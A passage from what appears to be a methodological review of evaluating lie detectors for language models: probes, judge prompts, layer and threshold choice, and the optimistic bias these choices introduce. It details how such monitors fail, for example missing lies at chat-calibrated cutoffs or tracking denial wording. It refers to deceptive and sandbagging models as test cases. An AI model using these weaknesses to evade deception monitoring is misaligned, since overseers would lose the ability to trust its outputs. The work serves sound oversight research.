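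The 16 scenarios for choosing the layer yielded 2,560 responses per model. Qwen3.5-9B gave only two unsafe responses, both from the same family of scenarios, so whether a probe catches one of them changes its balanced accuracy by 25 percentage points. The probe also reads the activations before the reply begins, so the 2,560 responses provided only 80 different inputs, each with 32 sampled replies.

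Bonás and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Their chosen layer, 18 of 32, was of some use, since pushing its activations towards unsafe behaviour raised the number of unsafe calls in the test from 0 of 800 to 609 of 796. But two responses are too few to show that layer 18 was better than its neighbours.

The table compares six current rules for choosing a layer.

| Work | How the researchers chose the layer | Layer chosen |
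|---|---|---|
| Bajwa and Poesio | Cross-validation on the training pairs, earliest best layer | 12 of 32 for deception |
| von Klinski and colleagues | Held-out training data, or role-play dialogues for two probes | 18 to 36 of 80 |
| *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals* | Cross-validation grouped by software project, together with the token rule and regularisation | 7 to 21, by model |
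| Acharya and colleagues | Accuracy on the other two folds | Differs by fold |
| Bonás and colleagues | Separate scenarios | 18, 21 and 26 in the three smaller models |
| Al Zami and colleagues | Middle layer, fixed in advance | 40 of 80 for Llama |

The most common approach here is cross-validation within the training data, which protects the test set. Developers should not report the winning configuration's cross-validation score, however, because it is the highest of many and therefore biased upward. In the code-security study, which used probes to detect vulnerable code, the winners averaged 0.840 in cross-validation and 0.814 on 152 held-out functions. The largest drop was from 0.846 to 0.771, while two of the five probes scored slightly higher on the held-out functions. The average drop is in the expected direction, but with so few functions each score has a standard error of about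 0.03, so the drop is not a precise estimate of the bias.

### A layer fixed in advance

Fixing the layer before seeing any results removes the selection. Al Zami and colleagues did this with a detector built from role-play. They had each model answer questions as 12 deceptive and 13 honest characters, averaged the activations for each character, and subtracted the honest characters' average from the deceptive characters' average to get a direction. To measure transfer, they set the direction's sign on one dataset, scored it on the others, and averaged the AUROCs over all such pairs.

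On Qwen2.5-72B, transfer at the middle layer was 0.453, worse than guessing. When the researchers tried 16 depths, transfer stayed near chance through the first 71% of the network and then reached 0.852 at a later layer. They label this result post hoc. The depth curve uses a second set of Qwen role-play responses, which scored 0.469 at the middle layer, so it is probably fairer to compare 0.852 with 0.469 than with 0.453.

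Luck in the sample of replies can't explain a jump of nearly 0.4. The Qwen datasets contain thousands of replies, and resampling them at the middle layer gives differences in transfer a standard error of about 0.006. If transfer is about as noisy at each depth, picking the best of 16 equally good layers would overstate its transfer by only about 0.01. The late layer was therefore better on these datasets, but the average covers only four of them, so we would need new datasets to know whether it is also better on other kinds of lies. Even at its best layer, the role-play direction only matched an ordinary probe.

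A fixed layer can also give good results by chance. The next table shows how well the same detector transfers at the middle layer and at the layers about 5% of the network's depth before and after it.

| Model | Slightly earlier | Middle | Slightly later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.927 | 0.916 | 0.903 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.425 | 0.453 | 0.478 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.850 | 0.810 | 0.646 |
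| Gemma-3-27B | 0.425 | 0.921 | 0.832 |

The choice of layer hardly matters on Llama, but on Gemma a convention of reading three layers earlier would have turned one of the detector's best results into a failure. None of these scores benefits from selection, but a score from one fixed layer doesn't show how much the result depends on that layer, so it helps to publish scores for the neighbouring layers too.

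Papers also differ in which layer they probe. Liars' Bench uses layer 20 of Llama. Al Zami and colleagues trained probes with the Liars' Bench recipe and tested them on lies in which the model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. The AUROC was 0.109 at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer 40.

Another way to avoid choosing a layer is to average a detector's scores over all the layers. Al Zami and colleagues tried this on Llama. It raised the ordinary probe's mean AUROC from 0.778 to 0.807 but lowered the mean AUROC of every direction built without labelled lies. Averaging beat a randomly picked layer, on average, but did not beat the middle layer or the best one, so it is mainly useful for avoiding a bad choice of layer.

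### Which tokens to read

There are fewer ways to combine tokens than layers to choose from, but their results can differ more. Bajwa and Poesio compared a logistic-regression probe that averaged over the reply's tokens with one that read only the last token. On held-out facts like those in training, the averaging probe reached an AUROC of 1.000 and the last-token probe 0.996. On two other sets of deceptive dialogues combined, their AUROCs were 0.722 and 0.571, respectively. A developer who saw only the first comparison would have had almost no reason to prefer either probe.

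The best choice of tokens also depends on the behaviour. For sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), the last token worked best, because the sycophantic and candid replies followed one template and differed mainly in the final word. Averaging over tokens diluted that difference with words that were the same in both replies.

Al Zami and colleagues compared token rules for their role-play direction at the middle layer. Averaging was the default, and a different rule worked best for each model.

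| Model | Average over tokens | Best rule | Winning rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.899 | 0.910 | Highest-scoring token |
| Qwen | 0.441 | 0.675 | First token |
| Mistral | 0.762 | 0.772 | Average of the top 10% of tokens |
| Gemma | 0.900 | 0.900 | Average over all tokens |

Reporting the best rule for each model would have raised the average across models by 0.064, mostly because of Qwen. The gains on Llama and Mistral are small enough that selection could explain much of them. Qwen's gain of 0.234 is too large for selection to explain much of it, but the results with the default rule did not indicate that the first token would work so much better on Qwen.

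Developers who try several rules can report the results for all of them. Acharya and colleagues used the better of two token rules for each task and confirmed that every conclusion also held under the other rule. Their conclusions therefore don't depend on the small upward bias that comes from taking the better of two scores, although the scores themselves still contain it.

### Flipping the sign

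Reversing a probe's direction turns an AUROC of A into 1 − A. A detector that scores 0.30 therefore becomes one that scores 0.70, and it is tempting to call the original sign a mistake. If the developer decides this after seeing the test score, the reversal is a choice between two candidates whose errors are exact opposites. For a detector with a true AUROC of 0.5 and normally distributed noise, the reported score will average

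0.5 + σ√(2/π) ≈ 0.5 + 0.80σ

On AI Liar's 27 lies and 27 honest replies, σ is 0.079 at chance level, so a useless detector would average 0.563 if its sign were chosen on those same replies. That bias of 0.063 (0.80σ) is larger than the 0.56σ that two candidates with independent errors would produce, because when one sign scores below chance, the other scores equally far above it. Allowing the sign to flip at every layer of a sweep doubles the number of candidates.

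Flipping a direction's sign separately on each dataset inflates the results more. On Qwen, the role-play direction had AUROCs of 0.539, 0.187 and 0.597 on the three benchmark datasets, an average of 0.441. Reversing it only on the second would turn 0.187 into 0.813 and raise the average to 0.650. A single detector built from this direction wouldn't perform that well, because a user doesn't know which sign to apply to a new reply.

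Al Zami and colleagues avoided this by taking the sign from the training dataset and keeping it for every test dataset. This rule can lower transfer scores. On Mistral, an earlier version of the role-play direction scored 0.456 on one dataset, just below chance, so whenever that dataset served as the training set, the rule reversed the direction on all the others. Transfer came to 0.633, although the direction averaged 0.719 with its original sign. A small change in one dataset can therefore cause a large jump in transfer, which may explain some of the sharp changes between neighbouring layers.

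Apollo Research built one published probe from a single question, "Are you being deceptive?", by comparing the activations for the answers "Yes" and "No". The developers reversed the probe's natural sign, which treats the "Yes" direction as deceptive, because the opposite worked better in their results. With the reversed sign, von Klinski and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.196 on persona lies, so the natural sign would have scored 0.804. When they put the honest and false replies under the same persona prompt, the reversed sign did better than the natural one, with an AUROC of 0.655.

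### Selecting features before splitting

Some developers train a probe on a few selected features instead of the whole activation. The features may be individual entries of the activation, often called neurons, or the outputs of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Developers usually rank the features by how much their values differ between lies and honest replies, then keep the top few. If they rank the features on all the data and only then split it for cross-validation, the estimated performance can be far too high.

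Suppose there are 50 lies and 50 honest replies, and the activation has 8,192 entries, none of them related to lying. In units of an entry's standard deviation, the difference between its average on lies and its average on honest replies has a standard error of √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2.

The developer keeps the 20 entries with the largest differences in either direction. With so many to choose from, luck alone makes these differences about 3.3 standard errors on average, or 0.66 standard deviations. If the entries are independent, adding up all 20, each with its apparent sign, separates the lies from the honest replies by

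0.66 × √20 ≈ 3.0 standard deviations

which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.98. The true value is 0.5.

Cross-validation after the 20 entries have been picked doesn't reveal the error. The replies in the held-out fold were also used to pick those entries, so they show the same accidental differences as the training folds. Entries of real activations are correlated, which would usually make the inflation smaller than in this example, but autoencoders often have even more features to search.

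The remedy is to repeat the ranking inside each training fold, using only that fold's labels. The selected features may then differ between folds. If the folds have almost no selected features in common, the ranking was probably mostly noise, which a single ranking on all the data would have hidden.

Training the autoencoder on test transcripts is a lesser concern, because the training doesn't use the labels that mark which replies are lies. It resembles rescaling features with the test rows included, which Roth found inflated AUROC by less than 0.005.

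Even a feature that keeps its score on fresh data from the same source may not detect lying. Al Zami and colleagues scored 1,000 random directions at Llama's middle layer on the lies about hazardous knowledge, and the top 2.5% reached an AUROC of at least 0.926. Most of those lies are denials of knowing the answer and most honest replies are not, so checking only whether a reply is a denial gives an AUROC of 0.916. A search through thousands of features on that dataset would almost certainly find several that score above 0.9 because they respond to the wording of a denial.

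## Choosing the prompts that train a probe or instruct a judge

Developers also search over prompts. They train many probes on a pair of prompts, one asking for honesty and one for deception, and they give judges written instructions. A language model can write dozens of either in minutes, so these searches grow quickly. Natarajan and colleagues ran a large search over prompt pairs for probes. They first circulated the work as *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026) and later presented a revised version at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

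### How a pair of prompts becomes a probe

They used the Apollo Research recipe described earlier, training each probe to tell from the activations over a factual statement whether an honest or a deceptive prompt came before it. Each probe's training set had about 200 statements.

A difference-of-means version shows why the prompts matter so much. With N statements, its direction is

θ = (1/N) Σᵢ [ z(deceptive prompt, statement i) − z(honest prompt, statement i) ]

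Both terms contain the same statement, so subtracting one from the other removes most of the statement's content and leaves the effect of the prompts. Using new prompts therefore changes the direction more than using new statements does.

Natarajan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 57 pairs. Sixteen follow a 1991 taxonomy of human deception that includes white lies, concealment, bluffs and hoaxes. The concealment pair contrasts being open about the basis for a claim with hiding it. Seven control pairs cover behaviour that isn't deceptive, such as joking. The other 34 reword the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty.

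### What explains the differences between 2,000 probes

The researchers trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model, and scored them on the 150 replies they had set aside for selection. They then used an analysis of variance, which measures how much of the spread in scores goes with each choice. For a choice with several options, such as the layer, the share is

share = Σₗ nₗ (Āₗ − Ā)² / Σᵢ (Aᵢ − Ā)²

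where Aᵢ is the AUROC of probe i, Ā is the average over all probes, and Āₗ is the average over the nₗ probes that use option l. A share of 100% would mean that this choice alone determined the score.

| Choice | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| Prompt pair | 70.6% |
| Layer | 2.7% |
| Set of factual statements | 2.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% |
| Unexplained | 23.6% |

In the same analysis on a Llama model, the prompt pair's share was 71.0%. A choice with more options gets a larger share by chance, but 57 meaningless labels on 2,000 probes would explain only about 3%.

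The layer's small share is less general because the researchers compared only layers 20, 25 and 31. A wider sweep can find much larger differences, as Al Zami and colleagues showed with Gemma-3. If the researchers' sweep included the seven control pairs, those pairs probably also increased the prompts' share, since a probe trained to recognise jokes should detect lies poorly.

When prompts differ greatly in how well they work, searching over them is more worthwhile than searching over near-identical layers. These differences also reduce optimistic bias, because a clearly better prompt can get the highest score without luck. The remaining risk comes from choosing among good prompts that score nearly the same.

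### One probe for every lie, or one for each kind

After the sweep, the researchers fixed the layer, tokens and statements and compared prompts on ten datasets of lies.

| How they chose the probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research's default prompts, with no search | 0.689 |
| One probe for all ten datasets, chosen on the 150 held-out replies | 0.721 |
| The best taxonomy probe for each dataset, picked after seeing the test scores | 0.797 |

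The second row has no selection bias, since the researchers report that they never reused the 150 replies for evaluation. Its gain over the default is 0.032. If the replies are independent, each ten-dataset mean has a standard error of about 0.012, so the gain is probably real but modest.

The third row gains 0.108. The conference abstract calls this a "post-hoc oracle analysis", which assumes someone already knows which probe works best on each dataset. The summary for general readers on the paper's conference page omits that condition and says the team improved detection accuracy by 20% on average. The 20% appears to be the average of the relative gains on the ten datasets, one of which was 86%. Comparing the two means gives a relative gain of 16%.

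The 0.797 figure averages the results of different probes on different datasets, so even without any bias it would not be the accuracy of a single detector. A user who doesn't know what kind of lie to expect can't tell which probe to apply.

### How much of the gap is selection

The last two rows differ by 0.076. Part of this difference is a real benefit of matching the probe to the kind of lie. Another part is optimistic bias, because each dataset's winner was chosen and scored on the same replies.

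The single probe may also have been a poor choice. The researchers selected it using 25 honest and 25 deceptive replies from each of three datasets, so its average score has a standard error of about 0.03. A better all-purpose probe could easily have scored lower by chance, which would widen the gap without showing that different lies need different probes.

We can roughly estimate the bias from the dataset sizes. If all 16 taxonomy probes are equally good on a dataset and make independent errors, the winner's score is too high by 1.77 standard errors on average. The table gives this estimate for five of the datasets, using standard errors from the Hanley-McNeil formula at the best reported AUROC. The first three datasets come from MASK, a benchmark that gives models an incentive to lie.

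| Dataset | Honest / deceptive | Default | Best of 16 | Gain | Bias if all 16 were tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known facts | 84 / 125 | 0.374 | 0.697 | 0.323 | 0.063 |
| Doubling down on known facts | 84 / 125 | 0.565 | 0.727 | 0.162 | 0.061 |
| Disinformation | 31 / 94 | 0.842 | 0.901 | 0.059 | 0.048 |
| Sandbagging | 74 / 127 | 0.518 | 0.657 | 0.139 | 0.068 |
| Convincing Game | 163 / 397 | 0.984 | 0.985 | 0.001 | 0.008 |

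Luck can't explain the largest gains, but it could explain most of the gain on disinformation. The other five datasets gained about 0.08 on average. Two of them are very noisy because they contain few lies, 27 in AI Liar and 22 in Harm Pressure Choice. At an AUROC of 0.80, picking the best of several equally good probes would inflate the score by about 0.11 on AI Liar and 0.10 on Harm Pressure Choice, so selection alone could produce a gain of average size.

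The bias among tied probes averages 0.062 over all ten datasets, which is already less than the gap of 0.076, and the actual probes were not tied. Natarajan and colleagues checked for ties by splitting each dataset in half and ranking the 16 probes on each half. The same probe came first on both halves in 45% of cases, against 6.25% by chance. The average rank correlation was 0.69, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones.

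These correlations give an estimate of reliability, the share of the variation in measured scores that comes from true differences. Scores on the full dataset are less noisy than scores on half of it, so a correlation of r between halves corresponds to a reliability of

λ = 2r / (1 + r) = 1.38 / 1.69 = 0.82

The bias is multiplied by √(1 − λ), or 0.43, which reduces it from 0.062 to about 0.026. If the probes' errors are also correlated at 0.85, it falls to about 0.010. The true correlation is uncertain. Scores from six of the 16 probes correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.97, while scores from some others correlated less strongly.

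By this estimate, selection accounts for between an eighth and a third of the gap. The estimate is rough because it treats replies as independent and uses one reliability for all ten datasets. On the weakest dataset, the rank correlation was only 0.20, which corresponds to a reliability of 0.33, so about two-thirds of the winning probe's lead over the average probe would be due to luck.

The researchers could replace this estimate with a direct calculation. For each split, they would choose the best probe on one half, record its AUROC on the other half, then swap the halves. The held-out score, averaged over many splits, would show how much a developer gains by using labelled examples of the relevant lie to choose a probe. The single probe scores 0.721, so a ten-dataset mean near 0.73 would leave little gain, while one near 0.78 would confirm most of the reported gain. The split-half test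 already requires the necessary scores, but the paper reports only how well the rankings agree.

### The case for targeted probes

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that deception takes different forms and that developers should build probes for the lies that worry them most. Several of their results support this. The largest gains are well beyond what selection can produce, and some of the winning prompts match the kind of deception they detected best. Prompts about concealment worked best on sandbagging, where a model hides what it can do, and prompts about lying under pressure worked best on MASK's known facts.

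In one example, a model playing a company spokesperson had to choose between loyalty and the truth, and told the truth. The default probe still flagged the reply as deceptive, but the probe trained on outright lies did not.

The researchers also ran a test that avoids post hoc selection. They made synthetic datasets for the 16 kinds of deception and paired each with the probe trained on the same kind. The matched probe beat the default in 12 of 16 cases. If each case were a coin flip, 12 or more wins would occur about 4% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that a developer who knows the kind of lie can choose a better probe in advance. It doesn't show that the developer would gain 0.108. Lies written to fit a category are also probably easier to match to a probe than lies that arise in use.

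Using the varied prompts without matching them to the lie did not help in a separate test. Cooney and colleagues trained Apollo-style probes on the new prompt sets and tested them on their own prompted lies. Median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Accuracy rose for ten models and fell for 19, including Gemma 2 9B, the model used in the original search, where it dropped from 0.77 to 0.73. This suggests that the small gain from a single better probe may not carry over to new data. It doesn't contradict the case for matching prompts to particular lies, which this test didn't try.

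Natarajan and colleagues also argue that the prompts dominate because these probes detect the intent to deceive. The cancellation in the formula above is a simpler explanation, since it would happen whatever the prompts made the model represent. Von Klinski and colleagues tested another possibility, that the probes partly track whether a reply follows instructions, using questions where the wrong answer followed a formatting instruction and the right answer broke it. The Apollo probe trained on honest and dishonest prompts had an AUROC of 0.170, so it usually rated the correct answer as the lie, which is consistent with this explanation.

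### Rewording a judge's instructions

The prompt is often the main thing a developer can tune in a judge. Several studies have measured how much its wording matters, mostly on tasks other than lie detection.

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, wrote four rewordings of each published judge prompt they tested. Human annotators confirmed that the versions described the same task. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Kappa was 0.89 when one prompt was repeated, but averaged only 0.40 between the five wordings.

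Yet the wordings were almost equally good overall. On three datasets with human scores, the best wording's correlation with those scores exceeded the original's by at most 0.02, and no wording came first on all three. Optimistic bias is more likely when candidates are about equally good but often disagree, because chance then affects their scores differently and decides which one scores highest.

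For a judge that answers yes or no, the bias has a simple form. Suppose K wordings are equally accurate and any two of them disagree on a share d of the n test replies. Whenever two wordings disagree, exactly one is right, so the difference between their measured accuracies has variance d/n. With normal noise, the winner's accuracy is too high by

bias = m_K · √( d / 2n )

where m_K is the expected maximum used earlier. A developer can measure d without any labels by running two wordings on the same replies.

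Published measurements suggest that 10% is a realistic value for d. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, gave 25 judges pairs of equivalent instructions. When asked whether a statement was factually correct, the median judge changed its answer on about 10% of items. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), a small prompt change moved about 30% of one judge's ratings by a point, but only 11% switched between matching and not matching the human score. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two equivalent prompts gave different majority verdicts in 5 of 20 cases, which is a higher rate but has a wide margin of error because there were so few cases.

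With d at 10% and equal numbers of lies and honest replies, the formula gives these biases in balanced accuracy.

| Test replies | Best of 5 wordings | Best of 15 wordings |
|---|---|---|
| 54 (AI Liar) | 0.035 | 0.053 |
| 200 (Instructed Deception) | 0.018 | 0.027 |
| 1,000 | 0.008 | 0.012 |

Choosing among prompts adds little optimistic bias when the selection set is large. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 synthetic transcripts to choose among 15 judge prompts. They found that the choice largely held up on separate test data, but that further tuning tended to overfit.

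Judges that give a rating may be less stable than those that answer yes or no. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that rewording the prompt lowered agreement by 0.057 on factual correctness but by 0.181 on ratings from 1 to 5, after subtracting the disagreement that appeared when the same prompt was repeated. A lie judge that rates its confidence from 0 to 10 resembles the rating task, although a change in its rating affects the verdict only if it crosses the threshold.

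Some prompt changes also alter what counts as a lie. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) compared two judge prompts on the same model's replies to 200 test prompts. One led to a deception label in 23.5% of cases and the other in 30.0%, because the second also counted partial disclosures and deflections. In 81 cases where the two prompts gave different labels, human labels matched the stricter prompt 55 times and the other 24 times, a difference too large to be luck. If a judge also supplies the labels for a test set, changing the judge's definition of a lie changes every detector's score on that set, so developers need to settle the definition before they compare detectors.

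Developers can average the scores from equivalent wordings of a prompt instead of choosing one. When Subasic and colleagues averaged the scores from all five wordings, the correlation with human scores was 0.54, 0.55 and 0.54 on the three datasets, compared with 0.42, 0.47 and 0.49 for the original prompt alone. They did not test whether averaging five runs of one prompt would have helped as much.

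## Choosing the threshold

A detector that ranks lies well can still fail at the threshold its developer chose. The layer and prompt comparisons above mostly used AUROC, which doesn't depend on a chosen threshold and so doesn't measure this failure.

### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC is also the area under a curve that plots the share of lies caught against the false positive rate as the threshold falls. False positive rates below 1% cover only a hundredth of the curve's width, so a detector that caught no lies in that range and every lie beyond it would still have an AUROC of 0.99. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend judging detectors of jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) mainly by the share they catch at a low false positive rate. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) makes the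 same point about high-stakes monitoring.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) defends AUROC as its main measure because it studies how well activations separate lies from truths, and it leaves strict false-positive limits to future work. That is reasonable for its question, but users can't tell from its AUROCs how many lies a detector would catch in practice.

AUROC also compares lies only with honest replies from the same dataset. If every score in a dataset is lower than the scores of ordinary chat, AUROC can be excellent even though no lie reaches a threshold set on chat. This happened to Al Zami and colleagues with lies in which Llama denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. Their ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.936, but at the cutoff that flags 1% of chat replies, it flagged none of the 139 lies. The table compares this probe with two directions built from role-play.

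| Detector at Llama's middle layer | AUROC | Balanced accuracy at the 1% chat cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | 0.936 | 0.500 |
| Role-play direction, 25 characters | 0.912 | 0.500 |
| Role-play direction, 10 characters who deny or admit what they know | 0.919 | 0.910 |

The difference in the last column is not visible in the AUROC column. The third detector is also less useful than you would expect from its AUROC of 0.910, because it mostly detects denials. It flagged 88% of the lies and 95% of the honest denials, but only 135 of the 2,000 honest replies are denials, so these false alarms hardly lowered its AUROC. Four layers later, its AUROC was almost the same, at 0.908, but its balanced accuracy was 0.757.

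EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, reported similar gaps from Aletheia's Quest, a lie-detection contest held in July 2026. The next table shows results for a Qwen model on one of the contest's two validation sets. The last column gives the estimated balanced accuracy at the best possible threshold, assuming that the scores of lies and honest replies follow normal curves of equal width. This estimate is Φ(Φ⁻¹(A)/√2), where A is the detector's AUROC and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

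| Detector | AUROC | Balanced accuracy | Estimate for the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe averaging over the reply | 0.950 | 0.635 | 0.88 |
| Probe on a follow-up question | 0.989 | 0.818 | 0.95 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.854 | 0.500 | 0.77 |
| Judge | 0.964 | 0.828 | 0.90 |
| EleutherAI's own detector | 0.992 | 0.965 | 0.96 |

The first four detectors are the organisers' baselines, and a bad threshold lowered the balanced accuracy of the first and third by about 0.25. A detector that flags everything or nothing scores exactly 0.500. EleutherAI's detector lost almost no accuracy because of its threshold, although the team had received repeated feedback from this validation set.

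Cooney and colleagues found a similar difference between two probes on models trained to lie. Both had a median AUROC of 0.75, but their balanced accuracies were 0.52 and 0.65.

### The best cutoff on the test data

A developer can avoid a bad threshold by trying every threshold on the test replies and keeping the one with the highest balanced accuracy. This requires labelled lies and labelled honest replies from the setting where the detector will be used, which a user monitoring a new model rarely has. The reported score is also optimistically biased, because the threshold was chosen using the same replies that the detector is scored on.

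For a useless detector, we can calculate the bias exactly. Take n lies and n honest replies in random order and go down the list, adding 1 for each lie and subtracting 1 for each honest reply. The best threshold is where the running total peaks. Averaging the peak over all possible orders gives

expected balanced accuracy = 1/2 + (1/4n) · [ 4ⁿ / C(2n, n) − 1 ]

where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to place n lies among 2n positions. With 27 of each, as in AI Liar, a detector that guesses would average 0.576. With 100 of each, as in Instructed Deception, it would average 0.542, and with 1,000 of each, 0.514.

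Medical researchers have studied this bias for longer, because many diagnostic tests also give a number that needs a cutoff. They report sensitivity, the share of ill patients whom the test flags, and specificity, the share of healthy people whom it passes. Many choose the cutoff that maximises the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. This cutoff also maximises balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity.

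Leeflang, Moons and colleagues (2008), in *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection of optimal cutoff*, simulated studies of a test whose true sensitivity and specificity were both 84%. Studies that chose the cutoff from their own data reported about 90% for each with 40 participants, and 86% with 200. At a given sample size, the shape of the score distribution made little difference, which suggests that the bias would be similar for probes.

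*Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* repeated the exercise with samples drawn from a large database of real patients. It compared the accuracy at each sample's best cutoff with the accuracy of a fixed cutoff in the full database. Averaging its errors in sensitivity and specificity gives the error in balanced accuracy.

| Participants | Sensitivity too high by | Specificity too high by | Balanced accuracy too high by |
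|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.4 points | 0.6 | 3.5 |
| 200 | 4.9 | −0.3 | 2.3 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 | −0.6 | 0.6 |

At 200 participants, the two studies' results nearly match. In the patient data, the bias mostly affected sensitivity, probably because depressed patients were the smaller group, which made the sensitivity estimate noisier. A lie-detection dataset with few lies should show the same pattern.

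The chosen cutoff is even less stable than the accuracy. In *Data driven methods distort optimal cutoffs and accuracy estimate* (2021), which drew samples from one database on a postnatal depression questionnaire, the best cutoff ranged from 5 to 17 in samples of 100 and from 6 to 16 in samples of 200. Leeflang and colleagues tried three methods that depend less on individual scores, such as smoothing the curve before choosing a cutoff. These reduced the bias but worked less well when their assumptions were wrong.

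Tuning the threshold on a large test set raises the score only slightly. In *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (2026), a study of AI assistants, choosing the threshold on the test set for each run raised the average F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) by at most 1.5 points. The bias matters more when a developer tunes a separate threshold for each of several small datasets and averages the results. No single detector could achieve that average, and the same is true when signs are flipped separately for each dataset.

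### A cutoff from ordinary chat

Developers can keep the threshold from adding optimistic bias by setting it to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies, usually from Alpaca, instead of choosing it on the test data. This method needs no examples of lies, but it assumes that honest replies in the setting of interest score about as high as ordinary chat replies.

The 139 missed lies show one way this assumption can fail. The cutoff can also flag too many honest replies. Across the five Liars' Bench datasets for Llama, the 1% chat cutoff flagged an average of 3% to 23% of honest replies, depending on the detector. The highest rate came from a direction that Al Zami and colleagues built by contrasting questions the model can answer with questions nobody can answer. This detector caught 34% of the lies at the chat cutoff, but only 21% when the cutoff was set separately for each dataset to flag 1% of its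 honest replies.

Tehabsim and colleagues measured the same problem in jailbreak detection. They chose a cutoff that flagged 5% of 200 curated instructions, then applied it to harmless prompts from real users. One detector flagged between 12% and 27% of those prompts, depending on which of four language models it monitored. With 200 calibration prompts, chance would typically move the rate by a percentage point or two. The rest is distribution shift, so it would help to calibrate on prompts from real users, but not on more curated ones.

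A small detail in how a developer calculates the cutoff can change the share of lies a probe catches. Apollo Research reported that its probe caught 96% of the lies in the roleplaying set at the 1% chat cutoff. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this figure only by following the released code, which appeared to differ from the described method. The code took the 99th percentile of the scores for individual tokens across all the chat replies, instead of first averaging the scores within each reply. With the cutoff based on reply averages, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies.

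### A cutoff from the dataset's own honest replies

A developer can remove the mismatch with chat by setting the cutoff to flag 1% of the honest replies in the test dataset itself. This requires known-honest replies from the right setting, but no lies. Al Zami and colleagues applied this rule to six detectors on four models, and each detector caught fewer than half the lies on every model. The table gives the average share of lies caught by four of the six.

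| Detector | Llama, 1% flagged | Llama, 10% flagged | Qwen, 1% | Mistral, 1% | Gemma, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Role-play direction | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Knowledge direction | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Sum of the last two | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.30 |

The role-play direction caught the largest share, 0.47, and had a mean AUROC of 0.899. Adding the knowledge direction raised the mean AUROC slightly, to 0.906, but lowered the share caught to 0.38. A developer who chose between the two detectors by AUROC would have picked the worse one for strict monitoring.

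The 1% false positive rate is chosen rather than measured, because the cutoff is set using the honest replies in the test set. If the cutoff is the k-th highest of n honest scores, the expected false positive rate on new honest replies is k/(n + 1). The smallest of Llama's five datasets has 100 honest replies, so a 1% cutoff there depends on the one or two highest honest scores. With the cutoff at the highest score, the false positive rate on new honest replies would average about 1%, but it would exceed 3% in one case out of 20.

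A cutoff set on honest replies that also trained the probe will usually be too low, because the training pushed their scores down. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which uses probes to find reasoning errors, avoids this with cross-validation. Each reply gets its score from a probe that did not train on it, and the researchers set their strictest cutoff at the 99th percentile of those scores for error-free replies.

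### How many honest replies a 1% claim needs

Suppose a developer fixes the threshold in advance and then sees no false alarms on the 80 honest replies of the insider-trading set. If the true false positive rate is p and the replies are independent, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)⁸⁰

which equals 5% when p is 3.7%. At the usual 95% confidence level, a perfect record on 80 replies is therefore compatible with any true rate up to about 3.7%, and the developer can't claim 1%.

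To support that claim, the chance of seeing no false alarms at a true rate of 1% must be at most 5%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05,  so  n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

The developer needs 299 honest replies if none of them triggers a false alarm, 473 if one does, and 628 if two do.

A good detector would often fail the smallest of these tests. If its true false-alarm rate is 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of producing no false alarms in 299 honest replies. To give it an 80% chance of passing, the developer would need about 1,950 honest replies and could allow up to 12 false alarms. Replies that share a scenario provide less independent evidence, so the developer usually needs more of them.

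Even with enough replies, a measured false alarm rate applies only to replies of the same kind. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a guardrail for AI agents based on text similarity. The calibrated threshold gave no false alarms on 192 replies from each of two models, which would suggest a true rate below 1.6% for each model. When the request templates and source formats changed, the guardrail flagged 15 of 192 legitimate replies from one model and 69 of 192 from the other.

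### When lies are rare

These errors in the false positive rate look small, but they matter a great deal when almost every reply is honest. If a share π of replies are lies, and a detector catches a share β of them and flags a share α of honest replies, then the share of flagged replies that are lies is

βπ / ( βπ + α(1 − π) )

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) uses the same formula for detectors of robot failures. Suppose a model produces 100,000 replies, of which 100 are lies, and the detector catches 47% of lies, the best rate in the table above. At a false positive rate of 1%, it flags 47 lies and 999 honest replies, so about one flagged reply in 22 is a lie. At 3.7%, a rate that the 80 replies are too few to rule out, it flags the same 47 lies and about 3,700 honest replies, so about one in 80 is a lie. Reviewers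 then have more than three times as many replies to check, but balanced accuracy falls only from 0.730 to 0.717.

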